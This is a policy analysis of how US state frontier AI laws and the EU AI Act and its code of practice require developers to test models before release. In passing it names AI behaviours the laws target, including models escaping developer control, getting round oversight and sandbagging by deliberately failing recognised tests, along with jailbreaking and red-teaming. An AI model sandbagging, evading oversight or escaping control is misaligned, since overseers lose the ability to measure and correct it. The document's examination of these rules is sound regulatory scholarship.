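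The exemption lasted until June. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could not know without testing it. The Chamber overstated the problem when it concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, since a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it took on the full duties. The committee still agreed that it was confusing to assess a model "before it exists", and it saw little sense in fully exempting some of the models that the bill treated as inherently risky. It removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model.

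The committee also made the ban on release clearer. Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably meant only that they had to try not to.

In the February draft, a Frontier Model Division could have issued more specific requirements under the testing duties. The enrolled bill removed the Division and had the state's Government Operations Agency write guidance, which developers only had to consider. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions around five factors, which closely resemble the four considerations in section 22606(b). One factor was how carefully the developer had measured the risks "insofar as reasonably possible given the state of the art". The enrolled bill kept the idea of a rigorous investigation but dropped the reference to the state of the art.

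Between the committee's version and the final vote, "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care". Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, so that standard would have required the developer to know something about its model, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer whose only evidence was the inconclusive trial by Hong and colleagues could hardly claim reasonable assurance that its model gave novices no dangerous help. It could argue that it had taken reasonable care by paying for a large, well-designed experiment, but it would still have to explain why it released the model with the question unresolved.

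### Objections and replies

The best-known opponents of SB 1047 focused on innovation rather than its testing clauses. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Fortune (2024) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, wrote in an opinion article that the bill would harm American innovation.

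Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it asked large laboratories to test their models for catastrophic risk, as they had already committed to do. TechYes quotes him as saying he had spent the year refining the bill with Anthropic, open-source advocates and others. The Assembly committee similarly argued that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the developers claimed to follow.

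This is a good answer to the complaint about the cost of testing but a weaker one to the complaint about legal risk. A company can revise a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, and nobody can sue it for testing less rigorously than its competitors. SB 1047 would have changed both, so it would have increased developers' legal risk even if they did not expect to run more tests.

The Chamber of Commerce also argued that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm, since a developer cannot foresee every conceivable use of its model. For testing, the enrolled bill partly met this objection, because reasonable care would have required a developer to look only for the dangers that a careful company would look for. The developer would still have had to consider misuse by strangers, which the Chamber opposed in principle.

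In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, his letter to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) did not criticise the testing clauses. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Besides the point about smaller models, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance on national security risks.

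Newsom's point about high-risk settings suits a model that a hospital or bank has bought for one purpose. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, because the same model that summarises emails for one customer could help another attack a power grid, and the developer cannot tell in advance how customers will use it. Newsom's request for evidence also partly supports the bill, which would have required companies to keep detailed test records for the most powerful models, although most of those records would have stayed in the companies' own files. Zvi, who supported the bill, rejected the stated reasons, writing after the veto that he did not believe Newsom found the bill insufficiently comprehensive and pointing to the heavy lobbying against it.

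### Too vague and too strict?

Critics have called frontier AI bills both too vague and too strict, and a bill can be both. If a company cannot tell how much testing is enough and faces severe penalties for doing too little, it may keep testing long after it has stopped learning anything useful, or withhold its model.

The criticism that SB 1047 was strict fits the February draft much better than the enrolled bill. The draft was strict because it was detailed. It gave developers a long list of guidance to implement and required them to set passing test results in advance. Most of the amendments that loosened the testing duty also made it vaguer. Under the enrolled bill, a developer that had followed a protocol as good as its competitors' would have had a strong defence, and it would have faced a civil penalty only after harm or an imminent threat. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi called reasonable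 care the default standard in common law and stressed that nobody would have to prove anything or prevent every harm. The ban on release in section 22603(c) was an exception because it depended on the model's risk and did not mention care.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care requires because courts have decided many road accident cases. No court has decided what a careful developer does before releasing a frontier model, and the first judgment might have come only after a disaster. Published protocols and state guidance would have filled in some details over several years, but the first companies to comply would have had to guess. The legislature could have avoided this by naming tests and pass marks, but it would have risked writing a benchmark like Cybench into law.

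### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). (TFAIA abbreviates SB 53's official title.) The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) borrows a good deal from SB 1047 but is much shorter, and its testing duty is less direct.

The first RAISE Act required a large developer, before deploying a frontier model, to implement a safety and security protocol that described "in detail" its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure also had to cover whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user, and whether somebody could increase the risk by misusing or modifying the model, combining it with other software, or using it to create another frontier model. Unlike SB 1047,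 the act listed running the model with "increased computational resources". Some models solve harder problems when they have more time or more attempts, so a test with little computing power can underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

SB 1047 required developers to assess the model before release, and the RAISE Act required them to implement a document describing a testing procedure, but neither had a clause that directly ordered testing. Implementing the document presumably meant running the tests. The Act required developers to describe the procedure in detail but not to take reasonable care in choosing it, so a thorough description of weak tests could have met this requirement.

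The record-keeping clause closely followed California's. A developer had to keep enough information about its tests and results for third parties to replicate them, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. An earlier New York Senate print of the bill applied this duty to tests used in any assessment of the model. The version that passed covered only assessments required by the Act or the developer's own protocol, so a company would have had no duty to record a worrying experiment it ran outside that protocol. The earlier print also required annual audits and a protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it, but the legislature dropped both requirements before the final vote.

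Section 1421(2) made up for some of this by prohibiting large developers from any deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer that had chosen weak tests and missed a serious danger would have broken this rule even if it had followed its protocol well. The attorney general could have sought a penalty before anyone was hurt, which made the rule stricter than SB 1047.

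The Future of Privacy Forum lists the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", a legal term for responsibility that does not depend on fault. This is accurate in one respect, since the clause made no exception for a developer that had tested carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. But a court would have had to decide whether the risk was *unreasonable*, which involves much the same weighing of costs and dangers as negligence. The Act did not specify whether to judge the risk by what the developer knew at the time or by what came to light later, and it had no equivalent of SB 1047's list of considerations. As a result, even a developer with excellent records could not have been sure that they would help it.

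In a letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, argued that developers cannot foresee every harm and would probably stop offering advanced models in New York, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This argument overlooked that the Act held developers responsible for other people's misuse only if it was reasonably foreseeable. The Alliance also complained that the protocol added busywork "without clear standards for satisfactory procedures and mitigations". That complaint was fair, because nothing in the Act described a satisfactory test.

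The RAISE Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, relied on the developers' own findings. Their summary on the New York State Senate website cites OpenAI's conclusion that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The summary also describes the bill as making companies publish their risk evaluations. The text that passed, however, required them to publish the protocol but only to keep the test results.

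Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that the legislature would enact the following year. According to Wikipedia's article on the Act, the negotiations removed the June text's ban on deploying a model if the company's tests revealed an unreasonable risk. Under the amended Act, what a company must do after such a result depends largely on the commitments in its own framework.

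## Requiring developers to describe and follow their own procedure: SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The law requires large frontier developers to write down how they deal with catastrophic risk, publish the document, and follow it. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or set a standard of reasonable care.

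*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as a disclosure law, and most of the Act's duties do concern what a company must tell the public or the state. The exception is the duty to comply with the document the company publishes, which is the source of any duty to test a model.

### The ten matters in section 22757.12

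In AGORA's copy of the Act, section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
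3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) against tampering and theft;
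8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company does all this;
10. assessing and managing the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The section does not contain the words "test" or "testing". The nearest term is "assess", which is broader. A company can assess a model by running hundreds of experiments on it or by writing a memo arguing that the model is too similar to its predecessor to need any, and the Act does not distinguish between the two.

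The words "describes how" and "approaches" also give developers considerable discretion. On the fifth matter, a company could say that it hires outside testers only when its own staff lack the expertise, or perhaps even that it never hires them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) read the bill this way in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, writing that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

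The Act probably does not let a developer report that it makes no assessments at all, although "whether", taken literally, would allow this. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no method of assessing anything would hardly qualify. The third matter also presupposes that the developer has assessment results to act on. So the Act assumes some form of assessment but does not order one or set a minimum quality for it.

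The second matter is oddly worded. Read strictly, it has the developer assess its *thresholds*, which could mean checking whether they are set at sensible levels. The third matter, however, makes sense only if the developer also assesses its models against those thresholds, because mitigations are applied to models. A court would very likely read the second matter that way, but the drafters could have avoided the question by writing "testing models against thresholds".

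### How a company's own sentence becomes a testing duty

Suppose a company's framework says that, before releasing a frontier model, it will compare how novices with and without the model perform on a laboratory task, and that it will treat a 50 per cent rise in the success rate as crossing its threshold. California law does not itself require this trial, but once the company promises it in the framework, the company must run it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it releases a model without doing so. A competitor whose framework mentions only benchmarks has no such duty, even if its model is more dangerous.

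The company also sets the consequences of a bad result. It must withhold a model that crosses the threshold if it has promised to, but if its only promise is that senior management will take the result into account, it can release the model as soon as they have considered it.

Even a numerical threshold can leave the outcome unclear. The trial by Hong and colleagues produced an estimate of 1.42, just below the invented company's limit of 1.5, but the top of their interval is 2.62, far above it. Unless the framework specifies which figure counts, the company can use the estimate and argue that it has complied.

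A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the Act does not require advance notice. On a literal reading, a company could drop the laboratory trial from its framework, release a model a week later, and explain the change up to three weeks after that. The attorney general could reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, and the text does not clearly settle the point.

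### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Every frontier developer must report basic facts, including the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework.

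The summaries only have to cover assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework. A developer has no express duty to summarise a worrying experiment that its framework does not mention, so a short framework can mean a short report. The Act also does not specify how much a summary must contain. "The model did not reach our biology threshold" is arguably a summary of a result, but readers cannot tell from it which test the company ran, how many attempts it allowed, or how close the model came. SB 53 has no equivalent of the requirement in SB 1047 that would have made developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

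A company can comply by including the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that developers already publish with a new model. This adds little work for companies with thorough system cards. In the Act's findings, the legislature declared that existing reports were not always consistent or sufficient and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The Act makes reporting mandatory but does not prescribe a format, a common measure or a minimum set of results, so two companies can still describe their models' abilities in biology using tests whose results cannot be compared. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

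### Internal use and redactions

Transparency reports come too late to cover a model that a company is already using internally. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This wording is broader than that for transparency reports, which covers only assessments under the framework. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. The public will not see the summaries, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law and requires the Office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

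Developers can also redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Some redactions of test results are easy to defend, since a detailed account of how red-teamers got a model to explain a step in making a nerve agent would be dangerous to publish. But a company could claim that its choice of tests is a trade secret, and outsiders could not easily check this. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would presumably have to obtain the full version through an ordinary investigation or a lawsuit.

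### What the California report recommended

SB 53 grew partly out of a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto of SB 1047. He appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, the researcher who had written against the bill, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted it at length when it analysed SB 53 for a hearing on 16 July.

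On testing, the working group mainly recommended disclosure. It called transparency about pre-release assessments by both developers and outsiders vital, because these assessments are early indicators of how a model may affect society. It cautioned that people may wrongly take them as assurances of safety. It also wanted developers to publish their safety cases, the structured arguments by which they conclude that a model is safe enough.

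The group did not think disclosure was sufficient, because developers can only disclose what they know and, it argued, cannot fully understand such a new technology by themselves. Third-party evaluators could help because there are potentially thousands of them, they have more varied backgrounds than AI companies' staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. The group also suggested that states could draw on federal AI institutions' expertise to carry out standardised risk evaluations. This suggestion is the closest that the passages quoted by the committee come to a common test for every developer, and SB 53 does not include it.

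People who commented on the group's draft in March 2025 had warned that third-party evaluation was immature, that the field lacked evaluation standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. These comments are a good reason not to write particular tests into a 2025 statute, since the legislature would have had few accepted tests to choose from. They also weaken the case for relying on disclosure, because the public will learn little from a company's summary of its own measurements if nobody can measure the danger well.

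### What the legislature cut between July and September 2025

The July version of SB 53 would have required much more information about tests than the enacted law does. The table compares that version, including the changes that its author, Senator Wiener, accepted at the July hearing, with the enacted law.

| Subject | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe every item "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each matter |
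| Testing procedures | Describe those used for misuse, malfunction and escape from control | Not mentioned |
| Thresholds | State them, how the developer will tell whether a model has reached them, and what it will do then | Describe the approach to defining and assessing them, and to applying mitigations |
| Repeatability | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Not mentioned |
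| Decision to release | Explain the reasoning, and any limitations in the assessments behind it | Not mentioned |
| Third-party evaluators | Disclose their access before release, their independence, and any constraints on their work or on what they could reveal | Summarise how far they took part |
| Internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report it to the state as a critical safety incident | Not mentioned |
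| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

The lost provisions on testing procedures and repeatability matter most to anyone trying to judge a developer's tests. The committee had added the clauses on thresholds in July because it thought a description of testing procedures was not enough. It pointed to Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which the companies had reported how close their models were to a danger level. The committee reasoned that if developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports.

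That plan depended on both the thresholds and the testing procedures. Thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" level in biology are written descriptions, and two teams could apply one quite differently unless they also know how the company measured it. The enacted text kept the thresholds but dropped the testing procedures, so a company can publish a danger level while revealing little about how it decides whether a model has reached it.

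The September amendments were meant to address opponents' objections, according to the committee's analysis that month. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had complained that the required disclosures were "far too specific". In September, the Chamber and two other groups thanked the bill's author for changing the level of detail, although they still wanted further amendments. The legislature had little time to consider the new text, which is dated 5 September, before the Assembly voted on 12 September.

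The change also narrowed what the tests need to look for. The July text treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The Chamber objected that existing software could already assist an attacker. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk leaves out helping a person carry out a cyberattack. Another amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so a contract red-teamer who tells the state about a danger has less protection than an employee who does the same.

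The enacted version makes the protocol easier to write but is firmer about following it. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocol, and the final text added "comply with". A court might have read "implement" to mean much the same, but a company could have argued that it had implemented a protocol by setting up the procedures, even if it sometimes departed from them.

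### New York and Illinois

The other two states adopted California's model with few changes to testing. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes the same framework duty and names no tests, although it lets a state office make rules that could add detail later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

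The text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists the same ten matters in nearly the same words as California's. Besides adding the yearly audit, it differs slightly on disclosure:

- Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".
- If a developer wants to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, the state's emergency management agency has a say. In California, the developer sets the schedule and only has to tell the state.
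- A developer may be able to satisfy the whole Act by complying with an equivalent federal regime that the agency has designated, provided that regime also requires independent audits. California's comparable clause covers only the reporting of safety incidents.

The machine-readable requirement is a modest step towards comparing developers' results. A computer can collect files from every company, but Illinois does not specify which fields the files must contain. One company's machine-readable file could give a benchmark score with the number of attempts, while another's could contain only a paragraph of general assurances.

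Some of SB 315's duties start on 1 January 2027 and others on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the first date, when the Act takes effect, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the second, when the framework and audit duties start. The framework clause in the text that the Senate passed in May 2026 opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none and lists no House amendment, so the version that the governor signed should have the same date.

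SB 315's transparency report clause has no starting date of its own, so it appears to apply from January 2027. But the report must summarise assessments that a large developer made under its framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until a year later. A developer might argue that it has nothing to summarise until then, but this looks weak because SB 315 defines a framework by its content, not as a document that Illinois requires. A framework already published under California law would fit the definition.

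### What critics and supporters argued

In July, the committee considering the bill strongly questioned letting developers set their own procedures, which it compared to letting students grade their own exams. It argued that transparency is meaningful only with a clear standard of accountability. The committee's remedy was the yearly audit, but under the text it proposed, the auditor would have checked only whether the company followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear. Developers would still have chosen their own tests, and the auditor would not have assessed whether those tests were any good.

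Anthropic, which the law covers, supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. That description fits the first draft of SB 1047 better than the version Newsom vetoed. Anthropic said the new rules would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It also warned that without a law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

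This warning is a strong reason to have some law, but a weaker reason for SB 53's testing duty. If the leading companies already do what SB 53 requires, the law will not lead them to run many new tests. It can stop a company from quietly abandoning its tests, because the company must follow its framework and publicly justify any material change, but the company can still lower its standards openly.

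The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, made nearly the opposite complaint about the July draft. It objected that developers would have to produce detailed plans for "every conceivable misuse scenario". That overstated the bill, which required them to describe the testing procedures they used. The association also complained that the bill lacked "clear technical criteria" for risks such as a model evading human control, so companies could not know when they might face an investigation. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the obvious way to supply such criteria is to name tests and results, which would have made the law more prescriptive.

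The California Chamber of Commerce suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, but it wanted them used to decide which models the law should cover rather than which were safe to release.

The Chamber argued against detail on grounds of security and flexibility. It compared publishing security practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. The comparison works for the protection of model weights but less well for most testing procedures. An attacker gains little from knowing that a company gives each model ten attempts at a hacking benchmark. Where a test description would help an attacker, as with some work on biological weapons, the developer can redact it.

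The Chamber argued that a company should not be "beholden" to a technique just because its published protocol names it, when a better one has become available. Binding companies to their own words does have this drawback, but SB 53 keeps it fairly small. A company can revise its framework at any time, or commit from the start to a named test "or a more demanding one". AEI's defence of transparency relies on much the same argument as the Chamber's, which is a better reason for a legislature to avoid naming tests than for developers not to have to name the ones they currently use.

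### The incentive to write a vague framework

SB 53 penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so a weak framework is easier to comply with. If one company promises a laboratory trial with at least 100 participants before every major release, and dropouts leave it with 90, it has broken the law. A second company that promises "a range of appropriate evaluations, which may include studies with human participants" can skip the trial and still comply. A lawyer would advise the first company to borrow the second's wording. SB 1047 would have exposed both companies to a comparison with their competitors' protocols, but under SB 53 the quality of a competitor's framework has no direct legal effect.

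Several parts of the text weigh against accepting a vague framework. The Act requires the framework to describe *how* the developer approaches each matter. A company that writes only "we evaluate our models using industry-leading methods" has not described how it evaluates them. The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general could challenge a framework that was empty on one of the ten matters even if the developer had not broken any promise in it. The definition's reference to "technical" protocols supports such a challenge, as do the legislature's finding that the public needs objective reporting and its instruction to construe the Act liberally. None of this indicates how much detail is enough, and a framework with one concrete paragraph on each matter might well survive a challenge.

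The rule on modifications helps when a company's framework is already specific. The legislature found that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the Act. If one of them replaced a numbered list of tests with a general statement, that would probably be a material modification, and the company would have to publicly justify the change. A company writing its first framework can be vague from the start.

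Standards could also make frameworks less vague over time, because every framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body agreed on a method for measuring how much a model helps novices in biology, a company that ignored it would have to explain its decision or leave an obvious gap in its framework. This requirement adds little while there are few accepted standards.

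The working group also expected competition to help. It argued that when safety measures are public and verified, companies will want to match the best of them, because customers and critics can see any shortfall. The group was assuming third-party verification as well as disclosure, but California enacted mainly the disclosure. Readers can still compare published frameworks, but a company with a vague framework is harder to criticize for falling short of it than a company with a precise one.

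The July draft dealt with this problem more directly. It would have required the auditor to identify any part of a developer's protocol that was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". SB 1047 had a similar requirement for the protocol itself. The enacted California law has neither requirement. Illinois restored the yearly audit but does not require the auditor to report on clarity. An Illinois auditor who finds a promise too vague to check could choose to criticise it, but could also conclude that the company has substantially complied.

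## Requiring evaluation at the state of the art: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike SB 53, Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum quality for a developer's tests, though it leaves the choice of tests open. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing aimed at identifying and mitigating systemic risks.

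### What the wording of Article 55 requires

The duty to evaluate is the clearest part of the provision. A provider that runs no evaluation has broken the law, however the rest is interpreted. In California, by contrast, a developer must run a particular test only if it has promised to do so in its own framework.

"Standardised protocols" is harder to apply. The Act has a separate term, "harmonised standard", for a document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models appears to exist yet. If legislators had meant only those documents, this part of the duty would have no effect until the first one was published, so they presumably meant something wider. The phrase could cover a benchmark that several laboratories run in the same way, or a procedure that one company has written down and applies to all its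 models. Under the second reading, a company could comply using a test that nobody else accepts, as long as it applied the test consistently.

The Act's documentation rules suggest that legislators expected gaps in the public methods for evaluating models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. For models with systemic risk, the list includes evaluation strategies and results, based on public protocols and tools where available and on other methods otherwise. A provider that found no public protocol for measuring whether a model would resist a shutdown would still have to evaluate that risk another way and explain how.

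"State of the art" is in tension with "standardised". A test usually becomes standard after many people have used it for some time, and by then it may be out of date. A provider could fairly have called Cybench state of the art when it came out, but not eighteen months later.

European lawyers have worked with the phrase "state of the art" for decades. In its 1978 Kalkar decision, about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three standards. The "generally accepted rules of technology" are those most practitioners already follow. The "state of the art" is more demanding, because it can include a method before most practitioners have accepted it. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever the latest science considers necessary, even if nobody can yet build it. The EU's Court of Justice would interpret Article 55 for itself. If it took a similar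 view, a provider could not excuse an outdated test by showing that its competitors used the same one, but it would not have to use a method that existed only as a research proposal.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers accept among themselves as the best at the time. If one company develops the best test and keeps it secret, its competitors cannot know that they have fallen behind. SB 1047's first draft had the same problem, and the code does not explain whether a secret method counts as state of the art.

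Adversarial testing is the only kind of evaluation that Article 55 names, and a provider can do it without any standard. The Act does not specify the number of testers, their skills or their hours, though the attacks on Anthropic's guarded model showed that these details can decide the result. One afternoon of red-teaming counts as adversarial testing, so the Commission would have to rely on the words "state of the art" to argue that it was not enough.

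### Three ways to show compliance

A harmonised standard would give a provider the most protection. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the obligations that the standard covers. The Commission would then have to show that the provider had not complied.

Until such a standard exists, Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, facilitates these codes. The code was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate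 way to demonstrate compliance.

Signing the code does not create a presumption of compliance, but it has practical benefits. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement will concentrate on the code for providers that adhere to it, and that a provider opting out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 supports the expectation about fines, because it requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when setting the amount.

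A provider that uses neither a standard nor a code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Under Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider may choose this route even when a code is available. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

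The EU changed part of this scheme in July 2026. The original Article 56(6), reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended its effect to companies that had not signed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with one that only has the Commission assess and monitor codes and publish its view of their adequacy. The amended *Article 56* still allows the Commission to write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

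The same regulation requires the Commission to request new standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring. According to its preamble, late standards had made compliance with the rules for those systems more burdensome than expected. Neither passage concerns Article 55.

### The steps before and after a test

The Safety and Security chapter divides its ten commitments into numbered measures. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 deal with evaluations, and the surrounding measures determine their purpose and what follows from them. A provider must complete the whole sequence at least once before it places a model on the market. During development, it also runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses, such as an amount of computing power. These tests do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3.

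The provider first identifies risks, which under Measure 2.1 must always include the four categories listed in Appendix 1.4, from CBRN weapons to harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, starting from five broad types that include risks to public health and to fundamental rights. Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, a provider might describe a criminal group with little technical skill that uses the model to break into hospital networks.

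In the analysis stage that follows, the provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as incident databases, research papers and expert interviews, and uses it to design the tests. After testing, it estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate".

Measure 4.1 covers how the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the provider from going ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The provider sets the tiers, as it does under SB 53, but it cannot satisfy the code by promising that senior management will consider a bad result.

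The provider must also leave a safety margin for the weaknesses of its own tests. Under SB 53, the hypothetical company with a limit on novices' success rate could rely on the central estimate from the trial by Hong and colleagues and ignore the wide interval around it. If the company signed the code, it would have to explain how its margin accounted for that interval. The code does not set the margin's size, so the company could still argue that its model was below the limit.

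### Which tests the code asks for

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and gives examples of methods:

- question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and task-based evaluations;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies, which are trials like the one by Hong and colleagues;
- model organisms, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it;
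- simulations;
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would require classified material.

The provider chooses among these methods, which must suit the model and the risk. Measure 3.2 itself requires only one kind, open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody anticipated. It lists red-teaming only as an example, although Article 55 requires adversarial testing, so a signatory that read the measure alone and skipped red-teaming could follow the measure and break the Act. Appendix 3.3 makes this less likely because it requires providers to test their safeguards under attack, for instance by trying to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions).

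Appendix 3.1 calls for "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides it into three parts. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the setting of the test. The glossary suggests showing it through large enough samples, repeated runs, checks that the test questions were not in the training data, and measures of statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers could repeat the work and get consistent results. This is as close as the code comes to explaining "standardised protocols", and it does not require two providers to use the same protocol.

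The trial by Hong and colleagues used random assignment and blind assessment, so it does well on several of these points, but it was too small to detect a real effect reliably. The code mentions statistical power but sets no minimum, so a provider with a similar trial could argue that it had met Appendix 3.1 by measuring and reporting the trial's power.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt may succeed if the tester gives it better tools, more computing time, clearer instructions or some extra training. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model's abilities. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

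The appendix sets two minimum levels of effort for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the provider's own scenarios, and they must give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. The first minimum depends heavily on the scenario, so a provider that imagines an unskilled criminal working alone has to do much less work than one that imagines an experienced gang. The code has no benchmark for elicitation comparable to the one for security, where the glossary defines one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

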